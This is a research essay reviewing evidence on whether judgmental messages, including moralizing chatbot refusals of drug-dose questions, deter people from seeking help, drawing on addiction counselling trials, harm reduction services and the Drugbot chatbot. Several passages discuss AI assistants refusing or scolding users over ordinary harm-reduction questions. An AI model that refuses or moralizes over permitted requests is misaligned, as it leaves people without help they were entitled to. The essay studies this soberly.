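Harris's team ran two more studies, with 491 undergraduates and 417 people aged 18 to 75, to find out why reactions differ so much. Patients who condemned what they had done tended to fare better than those who condemned themselves. Harris contrasts people who say "I smoke" and seem to think they could stop with people who say "I'm a smoker" and may feel resigned to it.

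The physician's apparent motive mattered too. Harris found no positive reactions among patients who thought a doctor was deliberately trying to make them feel shame or guilt. But this is a correlation between memories. A patient who left angry may decide afterwards that the doctor meant to hurt them, and one who quit smoking may remember the scolding favorably.

Harris's findings have mixed implications for a chatbot that calls drug use "reckless and wrong" and tells the user to think about the people who care about them. Calling drug use wrong condemns the act more than the person, which might be less harmful. But many users would take the mention of people who care about them as a deliberate attempt to make them feel guilty.

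Weight and sex were the most frequent subjects of shaming in both later studies. WRVO (2025), a public radio outlet, reports that Christa Reed dropped out of regular medical care for two decades because she was weary of lectures about her weight. A single case can't show how common such long absences are or how they affect health.

Patients who sense disapproval may be right. WRVO also cites a 2023 study in which a third of physicians said they felt repulsed when treating patients with type 2 diabetes, which is sometimes linked to obesity, and 39 percent said those patients tended to be lazy.

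### Where people went instead

A patient shamed by one clinician may find another. Michael Jaeb, a nurse who reviewed research on shame, told WRVO that some patients instead extend that shame to the whole health care system. Where those patients then seek help depends on what else is available.

Some patients went to places that suited them better. Swedish patients in *Perceived healthcare stigma among patients in opioid substitution treatment* said they avoided ordinary primary care but felt safer at the addiction clinic or the needle exchange. People with HIV in *Stigma, HIV and health*, a synthesis of qualitative research, sometimes chose larger medical centres or travelled outside their community for care. A larger centre may well have been an improvement, although the journey was a drawback.

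Price and colleagues report that some people came to rely on emergency departments instead of preventive care. An emergency department can treat an abscess, but later than a family doctor would have.

*Epidemiology of acute infections in people who inject drugs in Australia* links stigma to late arrival at hospital, unplanned departures and reliance on self-care. But people also treat themselves for reasons unrelated to anyone's tone. Allison, one of the Illinois interviewees, described using drugs to dull anger and hurt because the wait for a psychiatrist was months long. That is closer to a denial effect, since care was unavailable.

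Fear of judgment can also keep people from turning to friends and family. *Mental illness stigma and its impact on help-seeking behavior* surveyed 1,085 residents of eastern Saudi Arabia and found that 25.5 percent had avoided seeking help for a mental illness for fear of judgment or stigma, while 33.8 percent said the same fear would very likely stop them from discussing mental health with relatives and friends. Peers can also discourage disclosure to clinicians, as some of the Swedish patients did when they warned each other never to tell a doctor about their drug history.

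People who feel judged are probably worst off when they end up with no help at all. In one of the studies that Price and colleagues reviewed, stigma kept people away from harm reduction services, and they reused needles or took drugs alone. None of this research followed a group of patients to count how many ended up with each source of help or with none, so it can't show whether the moves did more harm than good overall.

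### How much of this is the judgment?

The evidence is mixed on whether stigma strongly deters people from getting care. Clement and colleagues reviewed research on stigma and help-seeking for mental health problems in 2015. According to *Barriers and facilitators of help-seeking among unemployed persons with mental health problems*, they found that more stigma was associated with less help-seeking. They also identified several reasons for the link, including a preference for keeping quiet and a clash between how people see themselves and the stereotype of a mentally ill person. But *Dominant Cultural and Personal Stigma Beliefs* cites the same review as concluding that the effect is "at best modest".

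*Dominant Cultural and Personal Stigma Beliefs* also describes two longitudinal studies with different results. Rüsch and colleagues found that self-stigma and expected stigma predicted service use in a clinical sample. Jorm and colleagues found that expected stigma predicted neither later service use nor depression outcomes.

Campbell, Riback and colleagues (2026), in *Does perceived stigma impact opioid use disorder treatment uptake?*, studied 97 people at New York syringe programmes who wanted buprenorphine, a medication for opioid addiction. They measured stigma at the start and checked 30 days later whether each person had an active prescription, a firmer outcome than most. The 39 people who had one had reported about as much stigma as the 58 who didn't.

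People who said their drug use had once prevented them from getting medical care were more likely to have a prescription, with an odds ratio of 2.64 (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 6.66). Campbell and colleagues suggest that these people may seek care often, and so have had more chances to be refused, or may be unusually persistent.

This result doesn't refute the German one. Everyone in the New York study already used a syringe programme and had asked for treatment, so the study left out people whom stigma had kept away altogether. Its sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Still, it shows that people can report a great deal of stigma and then accept care, which interviews about avoidance are unlikely to reveal.

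Even where stigma does keep people away, clinicians' words may matter less than their calls to the police or breaches of confidence. Emily, one of the Illinois interviewees, said her brother went to an emergency department, failed a drug test and left in custody because staff had called the police. She also said a counsellor had repeated her confidences around town, including to her mother, and that she had stopped telling providers about her drug use as a result.

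Patients may also worry about who will read their records. Another interviewee, Kelly, kept her drug use quiet because she didn't want everyone who handled her paperwork to read about it. When the 2018 surveys by Levy and colleagues offered the medical record as a possible reason for withholding information, people chose it for about a third of the facts they had withheld. A chatbot can't deny its users painkillers, but they may still wonder who can read the conversation.

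Urbanoski, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Defining culturally safe primary care for people who use substances*, asked Canadians who used or had used alcohol or other drugs to finish the sentence "I would feel safe going to the doctor if …" and then rate the answers from 1 to 5 for importance. Participants wanted respect, rating not being judged or labelled 4.23. They cared at least as much about competence, rating adequate treatment for pain 4.37, up-to-date knowledge of drug interactions 4.52 and accurate records 4.57.

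Some trials of counselling styles come closer to isolating a clinician's words than any of these surveys or interviews.

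## What have addiction and harm reduction services learned about judgment?

Addiction counsellors once used harsh disapproval as a treatment, and researchers have since compared it with gentler styles in randomized trials. Harsh disapproval made clients argue back and sometimes leave, but the evidence that it made them drink more is weaker. Harm reduction services also provide evidence, but the effect of their tone is hard to separate from the effect of the supplies they hand out.

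### Confrontation as treatment

In the middle of the twentieth century, many American therapists believed that addiction came from a defective character protected by denial. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) describes how this belief led counsellors to attack patients verbally. Counsellors reasoned that if patients couldn't see the truth about themselves, politeness wouldn't work, so they had to break down the denial.

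The main model for confrontational treatment was Synanon, a community for people recovering from addiction that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958. Its members played "the Game", a group session where they ridiculed and shouted at one another to strip away pretence. Early communities of this kind also shaved members' heads or made them wear diapers. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American treatment programmes had copied Synanon. Hazelden, an influential alcoholism treatment centre, sat patients in a "hot seat" while the group judged them against a list of 23 traits, 22 of them character defects.

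The confrontational method lost favour partly because it spread to people less able to bear it. At Synanon, all members gave and received abuse, but they also supported one another intensely. In later programmes, staff confronted clients who couldn't answer back, including teenagers, people with severe mental illness and people whom courts had ordered into treatment. Critics accused some of these programmes of cruelty. Hazelden dropped the method and wrote in 1985 that it had "found a better way".

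The evidence didn't support the theory either, since researchers found no personality that people with addictions have in common. White and Miller suggest that counsellors kept seeing denial because they were provoking it. Most people get defensive when someone accuses them, and the counsellor then takes the defensiveness as proof of denial.

According to White and Miller, no clinical trial in four decades of research had shown that confrontational counselling worked. Miller had a stake in this conclusion because he developed the main rival approach, but the trials they list do look bad for confrontation. In one from 1978, four times as many patients dropped out of a confrontational group as out of a behavioural one. In another, patients watched videos of themselves drunk, and 56 percent dropped out, compared with 10 percent of the control group.

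A trial in Dallas randomly assigned 137 older patients to one of two inpatient alcohol programmes. One had empathic staff who tried to build patients' self-esteem, and the other confronted patients with their past failures. A year later, the abstinence rate was more than twice as high in the empathic programme.

Several other trials found no difference in drinking. A Canadian trial of 100 offenders with substance use problems found no overall effect from adding eight weeks of confrontational group therapy to the usual regime. But those with low self-esteem reoffended more if they got the therapy. This fits the Frankfurt survey, in which the patients with the most self-stigma were the most likely to have hidden their substance use.

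These trials mostly compared whole programmes, which differed in much more than tone. Weeks of group humiliation also involve far more disapproval than a sentence or two from a chatbot.

### The 1993 experiment

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, came closer to varying tone alone. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers, 18 women and 24 men, to a two-session check-up with confrontational counselling, the same check-up with client-centred counselling, or a waiting list for the check-up.

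Miller and Rose explain in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that the same counsellors used both a confrontational and a client-centred style. In the first, they tried to persuade clients to change and challenged any resistance. In the second, they listened, reflected back what they heard, and drew out the clients' own concerns.

Clients who got the client-centred style voiced about half as much resistance and about twice as much interest in changing. Because clients were randomly assigned to a style, the style probably caused the difference.

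The result for drinking is less clear. White and Miller report that the client-centred group cut its drinking by 69 percent and the confrontational group by 41 percent. This large difference was not statistically significant because the study had so few people. Since the confronted clients also drank less, a check-up with a disapproving counsellor may still have been better than none.

The study's best-known finding, based on recordings of the sessions, is that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. The correlation was 0.65, so confrontation statistically accounted for about 42 percent (0.65 squared) of the variation in later drinking.

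That finding is a correlation, because although the researchers chose each client's counselling style, the number of confrontations also depended on how the conversation went. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Alcohol Treatment Matrix cell B1*, a British guide to the research, points out that the heaviest drinkers may have exasperated their counsellors into confronting them. Confrontation was also the only counsellor behaviour that predicted drinking, and when researchers test several behaviours in a small sample, one may show a strong correlation by chance.

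The evidence for an effect on resistance is stronger. Miller and Rose describe an earlier study by Patterson and Forgatch in which clinicians switched between directing and listening within a session. Clients' resistance rose when clinicians directed and fell when they listened, a pattern that would be hard to attribute to some clients being more difficult than others.

An experiment outside addiction treatment varied only a few words. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings, 90 people did stressful arithmetic, and an experimenter responded to their feelings with understanding, with dismissal or not at all. A dismissive experimenter might say, for example, that they were only adding and subtracting numbers. People who heard dismissive remarks felt less safe, were in a worse mood and were less willing to take part again. Understanding remarks made little difference compared with no response.

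If this finding carries over to refusals, removing reproach could matter more than adding sympathy. But this is one small study, and the remarks dismissed people's feelings without calling anyone immoral.

### How motivational interviewing works

Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as an alternative to confrontation. This counselling style draws out a person's own reasons for change. The counsellor still has a goal, such as less drinking, but tries to get the client to argue for it.

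Suppose a woman says that she takes Xanax after a few glasses of wine because she can't sleep otherwise. A confrontational counsellor might tell her that she is abusing drugs and is in denial. She would probably defend herself, and so end up arguing for the habit. In motivational interviewing the conversation might go like this:

1. The counsellor asks an open question, such as "What do you get out of it, and what worries you about it?" She says that it knocks her out, but that last week she couldn't remember putting her son to bed.

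2. The counsellor reflects this back and adds some meaning: "You want him to be able to count on you at night." Researchers call this a complex reflection. It points to a gap between what she does and what she wants.

3. The counsellor asks permission before giving information: "Would it be all right if I told you what the two do together?" When she agrees, the counsellor explains that the mix can stop her breathing. (If she had just taken both, the counsellor should skip the question and get help.)

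4. She objects that she has done this for years and is fine. The counsellor doesn't argue: "Nothing terrible has happened so far, and last week still bothers you."

5. The counsellor asks what she would be willing to try. She decides to leave out the wine on nights when she takes a pill, and to ask her doctor about her sleep.

NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, an entry in a US registry of treatment programmes, lists asking permission and avoiding direct confrontation among the counsellor's tasks. Counsellors call a client's remarks in favour of changing, such as worry about her son, "change talk". They call remarks in favour of staying the same, such as a claim to be fine, "sustain talk".

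The counsellor told her that the combination is dangerous, but did not judge her. An assistant that refuses to name a dose could also warn the user without judging them, though it often has only one reply to do so.

### How well it works

Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs* (2023) combined 93 randomized trials with a total of 22,776 participants. The table gives the effect on substance use in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing.

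| Compared with | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.89) | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.02) | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Assessment and feedback | No trials | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.40) | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) |
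| Another active treatment | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) |

These effects are small. An effect of 0.20 means the average person who had motivational interviewing did better than about 58 percent of those who had no treatment, where 50 percent would mean no benefit. The advantage almost disappears when motivational interviewing is compared with other active treatments, such as an education programme. Cochrane's reviewers had moderate to no confidence in the evidence because many trials had weak methods and their results varied widely.

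Other summaries agree. *Fresh Start*, a paper on a virtual reality programme for young drinkers, cites effects of 0.25 to 0.53 compared with no treatment or a placebo, and little difference from more active treatments. It adds that newer analyses, which pool data on individual participants, suggest smaller and briefer effects.

Motivational interviewing didn't keep people in treatment longer than other active treatments, either. The difference across 12 trials was −0.04 standard deviations, and the reviewers had moderate confidence in this result. If a non-judgmental style strongly affected whether people stay, one might expect motivational interviewing to have done better.

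But the comparison treatments were not necessarily judgmental, since a counsellor who runs an education programme can be kind. So these trials show that motivational interviewing as a package has little advantage over other decent treatments, but they can't show the effect of adding reproach.

### When counsellors warn or confront

In process studies, researchers code what counsellors and clients say in sessions and check whether it predicts what clients do later. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 such studies with 3,025 participants. Clients produced more sustain talk, meaning statements in favour of not changing, when counsellors confronted them, warned them or gave unrequested advice (a correlation of 0.16). More sustain talk was associated with worse outcomes (0.19).

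Magill and colleagues conclude that such remarks are harmful in motivational interviewing. Their numbers support a weaker claim. Multiplying the two correlations gives a rough idea of how much confrontation could affect outcomes by way of sustain talk:

$$0.16 \times 0.19 \approx 0.03$$

That correlation is close to zero, although confrontation might do harm in other ways. The recommended remarks, such as open questions and reflections, also went with more sustain talk, and the correlation was stronger (0.40). One reason may be that longer sessions contain more of both. When Magill and colleagues used proportions instead of counts, sessions with a larger share of recommended remarks had a slightly larger share of change talk (0.11).

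The trials also contained few confrontations, because the counsellors had trained to avoid them. Even a large harm from confrontation would therefore be hard to detect.

Some Swiss studies suggest that a single remark by a counsellor can affect whether counselling works. They drew on the army assessment that Swiss men attend at about age 20, which gave researchers access to a broad sample of young drinkers. In one study, 18 counsellors with very different levels of experience held sessions of 20 to 30 minutes with men who drank riskily. Most sessions contained at most one confrontation, warning or other remark that motivational interviewing discourages. Drug and Alcohol Findings reports that men whose sessions included such a remark cut their drinking no more than men who received no counselling.

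In a reanalysis of three trials, two of them Swiss, researchers warned that "even one behavior inconsistent" with the method could be particularly damaging. The same doubt applies as in 1993, since counsellors are more likely to warn a young man who has no intention of drinking less. But in *How does brief motivational intervention work?*, Gaume, Bertholet and colleagues (2012) found no direct connection between counsellors' skills and how much young men drank six months later.

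Most of these studies measured drinking or other drug use, but an early study of emergency departments measured help-seeking, which is closer to the question about chatbots. Researchers interviewed doctors about their experience with alcoholics. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings, doctors who sounded personally concerned rather than coldly professional had seen more of their patients take up a referral to the hospital's alcohol clinic. The interviews took place months after the referrals, so these doctors may have sounded warmer because their patients had followed their advice.

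### Needle exchanges and supervised sites

Harm reduction services could show whether people who aren't judged go on to get more help. Critics sometimes fear that providing clean needles will instead make people comfortable enough to put off treatment.

For 12 months, researchers in Seattle followed people who injected drugs. Compared with people who had never used the city's needle exchange, new users were five times as likely to enter drug treatment, and former users were 3.5 times as likely to stop injecting (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 5.9).

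The figure for former users is easy to misread because some of them may have stopped visiting the exchange after they quit injecting and no longer needed needles. The figure for new users is also hard to interpret, because people may first visit an exchange when they are already worried about their health and might have entered treatment anyway.

Even if the exchange caused all of the increase, its tone may not be the reason. Exchanges give people a practical reason to come back, and each visit is a chance for staff to mention treatment. Exchanges are also usually near the people who need them, and they offer some legal safety, which matters to people who have seen a hospital call the police. Comparing an exchange with no exchange measures the combined effect of tone and these other features.

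Location alone can make a large difference to whether people get help. *Scoping out the literature on mobile needle and syringe programs* describes a Canadian case in which a fixed exchange closed, leaving only mobile services. Clients and staff reported that access fell dramatically and that more people reused needles. The closure didn't bring in harsher staff, although clients may also have lost workers they trusted.

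People who reach treatment through a needle exchange also differ from other patients. *Drug abuse treatment success among needle exchange participants* compared 82 patients referred by a Baltimore exchange with 243 who arrived by the usual routes. The exchange's patients were older and more likely to be male, African American and unemployed. These differences may explain any difference in outcomes between the groups.

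A welcoming service doesn't remove other barriers to treatment. Among 139 needle exchange clients who had asked for a treatment referral, men's odds of entering treatment were about two and a half times women's. Having health insurance and living with children also made a difference.

Supervised consumption sites, where people take their own drugs while trained staff watch for overdoses, raise the same problem. Vancouver's site opened in 2003. *Insite*, an article defending it when its future was uncertain, reported more than 7,200 registered clients and 15,000 to 20,000 visits a month. These figures show that many people will use such a site, but not how many went on to treatment, or whether a sterner site with the same booths and nurses would have attracted fewer people.

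Better evidence may come from The Thistle, a safer drug consumption facility in Glasgow. Two universities are evaluating it, according to the University of Glasgow's *Evaluating the impact of the UK's first Safer Drug Consumption Facility* (2025), and their findings will inform the decision on whether it stays open. The researchers are studying the effects of the whole service, so they may not learn much about the effect of its tone.

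### The case for disapproval

Many people in the field still think clients need pressure. White and Miller cite a 2001 survey in which 46 percent of treatment staff agreed that "confrontation should be used more". Some people also recovered under the harshest regimes, including several of Synanon's early members, who got off drugs there for the first time in years. But they had also moved into a close community of people trying to do the same, so the shouting may not be why they quit.

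Family interventions look like a better example. In the version that the clergyman Vernon Johnson popularised, relatives surprise a drinker with a meeting, describe the damage and ask them to enter treatment. Early reports were impressive, but they covered only interventions that families had completed. When researchers randomly assigned 130 relatives and friends to three kinds of coaching, 70 percent of those in the Johnson group couldn't face the meeting and decided not to hold it. About 21 percent of the drinkers in that group entered treatment, compared with 64 percent where relatives had learned a behavioural approach. The meeting may work when families do hold it.

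Courts have sent drunk drivers to panels run by Mothers Against Drunk Driving, where victims and bereaved relatives describe what drunk drivers did to them. These panels ought to be a favourable test of whether moral seriousness alone can change behaviour. A study of 6,702 offenders found that attending made no difference to first offenders, and that women with earlier offences were twice as likely to be arrested again if they had attended. A later randomized trial also found no benefit for first offenders.

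The argument for direct advice is stronger. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings, a major English study called SIPS found that longer sessions based on motivational interviewing were no more effective than brief, simple advice. In Cochrane's review, "usual treatment", which included advising people to stop, did about as well as motivational interviewing. Telling people plainly that they should drink less doesn't seem to put most of them off.

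People also differ in how much direction they can take. *Less Directiveness by Therapists Improves Drinking Outcomes of Reactant Clients* used videotapes of 141 clients in alcohol treatment to rate how strongly each one resisted control, a tendency psychologists call reactance. Clients with medium or high reactance drank more afterwards if their therapist had been directive. Directiveness made no difference for clients low in reactance, so no group in the study did better with a directive therapist.

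A person who books an appointment about their drinking may want an expert to tell them what to do. Drug and Alcohol Findings contrasts this with a patient who came in about something else and is suddenly asked about alcohol. A person who asks a chatbot how many pills they can take is more like the second patient, because they wanted a number and hadn't asked for an opinion of their habits.

A programme can require abstinence without expressing disapproval. Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to stop drinking completely, yet White and Miller describe its early meetings as distinctly non-confrontational. Members responded to one another with their own stories rather than advice. Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients, compared four sessions based on motivational interviewing with two 12-session treatments, one of which introduced clients to the Alcoholics Anonymous programme. Miller and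 Rose report similar results in all three groups over three years, so a strict goal can work about as well as a flexible one.

Policymakers who worry about sending the wrong message also argue that a service that withholds disapproval will encourage drug use. Relias Media's *Needle exchanges do not boost drug use, study says* describes a randomized trial from 1997 to 2000 that tested whether needle exchanges have this effect. People with access to an exchange injected about as often as people who got needles in other ways. This answers the worry about needles, but the trial didn't test whether disapproval from staff would have made anyone inject less.

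### Drugbot

Drugbot is a chatbot designed to talk to people the way a harm reduction service does. The British charity Cranstoun runs it with a technology company, Substancy. It is free and anonymous for adults in the UK, and it answers from a database of sources that its makers have checked.

Drugbot will discuss doses, so it answers many questions that a general assistant might refuse. In Drink and Drugs News' *Screen time*, its makers give the example of a woman who has taken cocaine at a concert and asks whether an MDMA pill would be dangerous. Drugbot tells her that the safest option is not to take it, but that if she does, she should wait for the cocaine to wear off, take only part of the pill, and not take more too soon.

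Drugbot also has firm limits. It avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and it doesn't give its own guidance on medical detox or recommend medication, according to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*. If a message suggests a wound, a first injection or a risk of overdose, Drugbot directs the user towards human help. Its makers tighten these limits after errors. When Drugbot wrongly treated swallowing steroids as safer than injecting them, they told it to refuse every question about such drugs until they had added better information and tested it.

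This shows that a chatbot can combine strict refusals with a non-judgmental voice, but it is unknown whether the combination leads to better outcomes. Drugbot answered more than 20,000 messages in ten months, and Cranstoun counts more than 6,000 users in its first year. A panel of harm reduction experts rates samples of its conversations. Users also opened its tool for finding local services 735 times, though they may not have contacted a service. None of these figures shows whether people took fewer risks, had fewer overdoses or entered treatment.

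Drugbot gives people information that other chatbots withhold, so its popularity could come from its answers rather than its tone. A fair test of tone would also need a second version of Drugbot that refuses the same questions judgmentally instead of politely. Cranstoun has published no such test.

A smaller project has the same gap. Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change* describes a 2025 pilot in which Suffoletto and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to counsel young drinkers in the style of motivational interviewing. The 45 participants rated it highly, and most of what they said about changing their drinking favoured change. The pilot had no comparison group and didn't follow participants up, so nobody knows whether they drank less.

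## Do disapproving messages backfire or deter?

A refusal takes a few seconds to read, and the user has no relationship with whoever wrote it, so it is closer to a health advertisement or a website warning than to weeks of counselling. Experiments with such brief messages have had mixed results. Forceful or shaming health messages can make people angry and defensive, although much of the evidence concerns what people thought or planned rather than what they did. Warnings to people looking for illegal or borderline sexual images turned many of them away and sent some towards help.

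### Why an order can provoke resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people push back when something threatens their freedom to choose. He called the urge to win that freedom back reactance. In theory it works in four steps:

1. A message sounds like an order, such as "You must stop mixing these."
2. The reader feels that someone is taking a choice away from them.
3. They get angry and think of objections ("I've done it before and I was fine").
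4. They reject the advice, or do the forbidden thing to prove that they still can.

Researchers measure the second and third steps by asking people how they feel. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, people responded to statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "This message makes me feel irritated".

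A refusal goes further than an order because it removes the option of getting the answer from that assistant. Reactance theory therefore predicts some resistance even to a polite refusal, and that resistance would be part of the denial effect. Giving no reason may increase the resistance. *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on messages about changes to a smart thermostat, found that people were angrier (by about a third of a standard deviation) and had more negative thoughts (by about two fifths) when the message didn't justify the change. If this applies to chatbots, "I can't help with that" could annoy people even though it doesn't judge them.

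### How large the effect is

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies, most of which compared forceful and milder versions of a message, or messages about gains and losses. Forceful wording correlated with anger at 0.21 and with negative thoughts at 0.17. The anger correlation means that the average person who read a forceful message was angrier than about two thirds of those who read a milder one.

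Anger in turn had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how much forceful wording could reduce persuasion by making people angry:

$$0.21 \times (-0.23) \approx -0.05$$

That figure is very small, similar to the equivalent figure for confrontation in counselling. It may even be an overestimate, because the researchers controlled the wording but not people's anger. People who already disliked the advice may have been both angrier and harder to persuade.

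*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total, and got broadly similar results. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and that results varied widely between studies. Adding more forceful features, such as "must" or exclamation marks, didn't reliably produce a stronger reaction. The two analyses cover the same field and probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

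Neither analysis makes clear how the messages affect behaviour. Petrova describes the outcomes as agreeing with the message and intending to change, and the main figures in *Message effects on psychological reactance* combine all persuasion outcomes. A person can reject a message in a questionnaire and still follow it later. Shorey-Fennell and Magnan (*Reactance to anti-binge drinking messages*, 2019) looked at both intentions and behaviour among 244 young adults who had never attended college. They concluded that immediate reactance affected intentions but might not influence longer-term decisions or outweigh the benefits of a strong message.

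The forceful messages in these experiments also differed from moralizing refusals because they mostly gave orders or denied that people had a choice. "You're being reckless" is a moral judgment but not an order, and an order such as "Don't take those pills with alcohol" can be free of moral judgment. An assistant that dropped all directive language to avoid reactance might give only a vague warning about a deadly mixture.

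Some users may resist more than these averages suggest. According to *Ditch the directives*, an article from Hong Kong Baptist University, people resist a message more when it concerns something they do repeatedly. Someone who takes pills with alcohol every weekend might therefore object more than someone considering it for the first time.

### Shame on top of shame

Agrawal and Duhachek (2010), in *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages*, tested messages closer to moralizing. They wrote two advertisements about what drinking could do to "those you love". In one, friends and family saw the drinker's troubles, such as a hangover or a car accident, which made people in a pilot study feel ashamed. In the other, friends and family suffered from the drinker's actions, which made people feel guilty. The judging reply in the pills example resembles the second advertisement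 because it told the user to think about the people who care about them.

In the first experiment, 478 students wrote about a time they had felt ashamed, a time they had felt guilty, or an ordinary day. Each then saw one of the advertisements and later rated how often they planned to binge drink compared with the year before, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more).

| What the student had written about | After the shame advertisement | After the guilt advertisement |
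|---|---|---|
| Feeling ashamed | 4.26 | 3.67 |
| Feeling guilty | 3.66 | 4.33 |
| An ordinary day | 3.78 | 3.88 |

Students planned to drink more when the advertisement matched the emotion they already felt. Ashamed students who saw the shame advertisement scored about half a point higher than students in a neutral mood who saw it. The effect explained only about 1 to 2 percent of the variation in students' plans.

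A second experiment measured drinking and found much larger differences. After the same kind of writing task and advertisement, 71 students tasted a fruity mixer intended for rum or vodka. Those whose advertisement matched their emotion drank about 11 ounces, and the others drank less than 5. That is a very large effect for a few changed words, and the sample was small, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result. Drinking a mixer also isn't the same as choosing to get drunk.

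The students hadn't ignored the advertisements, since those in a third experiment, with 182 students, remembered more of an advertisement when it was a matching one. In the first experiment, students who saw a matching advertisement predicted that the average student would binge less. But in the second, those who saw one thought themselves less likely to get into a shameful or guilt-inducing incident after two drinks. They seem to have believed that the warning applied to other people but not to them.

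Agrawal and Duhachek call this defensive processing and argue that people do it to feel better. In a fourth experiment, ashamed students' average shame scores fell from 5.06 to 3.25 after they saw the shame advertisement. This explanation differs from reactance because people are protecting their view of themselves rather than their freedom. A measure of how prone students were to reactance didn't account for the results of the first experiment.

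This could matter for people who already feel ashamed of their drug use. Among 233 students who completed a questionnaire about how easily they felt shame, those with the highest scores planned to drink more after the shame advertisement, but there was no such pattern after the guilt advertisement. By analogy, an assistant that scolds someone with a lot of self-stigma might prompt them to think "that's for real addicts". However, nobody in these studies was asking for help with a drug problem.

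The researchers also did not measure the drinking or plans of students who had seen neither advertisement. A matching advertisement did worse than a mismatched one, but it might still have done better than no advertisement.

Whether shame helps or hinders a message may also depend on what else the message says. In *Guilt Versus Shame*, Duhachek, Agrawal and Han (2012) found that shame appeals were more effective when they described what people could lose by drinking irresponsibly, while guilt appeals were more effective when they described what people could gain by drinking responsibly.

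### Campaigns against drugs and smoking

The research company Westat found no significant overall effect of the US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on whether young people started using marijuana, according to Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, which quotes the US government's auditors. People often cite the campaign as proof that telling teenagers not to use drugs backfires, but the evidence for that is mixed. More exposure was associated with higher rates of starting in one round of the survey, and over the whole campaign in some groups, including girls and children aged about 12 and a half to 13. The campaign had no effect on whether existing users quit.

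Reactance may not explain the unfavourable results either. Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes a report by Robert Hornik and his colleagues, who thought the campaign might have changed children's beliefs about how many of their peers used marijuana. Children who keep seeing warnings about a drug may conclude that many of their peers use it. This could happen even if the advertisements were friendly and the children didn't feel judged.

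The government later rebranded the campaign to link avoiding marijuana with independence and personal goals. Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign* quotes research by Michael Slater and his colleagues in which young people who had seen more of the new campaign were less likely to start using marijuana. Reactance theory would predict that a message that respects independence works better. But both evaluations relied on young people's self-reports, and nobody randomly assigned them to see one campaign or the other.

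Smoking is the most familiar case for social disapproval as a deterrent. Over several decades, advertising, smoking bans and changing attitudes made smoking less acceptable in many countries, a process public health researchers call denormalization, and fewer people smoked. Disapproval plausibly contributed to the decline, but taxes, bans and information about cancer came over the same period, so it is hard to say how much.

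The advertising campaigns offer narrower evidence. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimated that a US government campaign prevented 348,398 people aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. That campaign focused on the harms of smoking. The "truth" campaign, described in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, directed much of its criticism at tobacco companies for hiding their products' health effects. Neither campaign's main message was that smokers are bad people, so their results don't show that shaming smokers works.

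Disapproval can also harm people who continue to smoke. Denormalization stigmatizes them, and some may feel unable to quit or may hide their smoking from a doctor. The same strategy could therefore keep many teenagers from starting while making it harder for some adults to get help. Users who ask an assistant about a drug they already take are more like the adults than the teenagers.

### Warnings to people seeking sexual images

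Some of the best evidence that brief warnings can deter people comes from Australian experiments on pornography. Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor, and his colleagues built a working bodybuilding website with advertisements for a fake pornography site called "Just Barely Legal", a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When young men clicked the advertisement, some went straight to the fake site's entrance page, and others saw a warning first. The researchers recorded whether each man then tried to enter. Those who tried were told the site was down for maintenance.

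*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 419 men to see one of four warnings or none. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, with 528 participants, used a different fake site, which offered men free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) used the "barely legal" advertisement again, with 474 men, and compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic ones.

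| Trial | Message | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 73% |
| 2021 | Police may use IP addresses to track users | about 51% |
| 2021 | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 43% |
| 2022 | The same text, with an animated arrest | 38% |
| 2024 | None | about 75% |
| 2024 | Deterrent, with an image | 35% |
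| 2024 | Therapeutic | about 40% |
| 2024 | Therapeutic, with an image | 47% |

Every warning in the table reduced attempts to enter. The 2021 trial also tested two warnings about harm, which were less effective than those about the police and the law. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, one said that health professionals believed the material could lead users to become aroused by children, and the other said that the people in it might suffer long-term distress. With the weaker of the two, 62 percent still tried to enter, and in groups of that size the difference from 73 percent could be due to chance.

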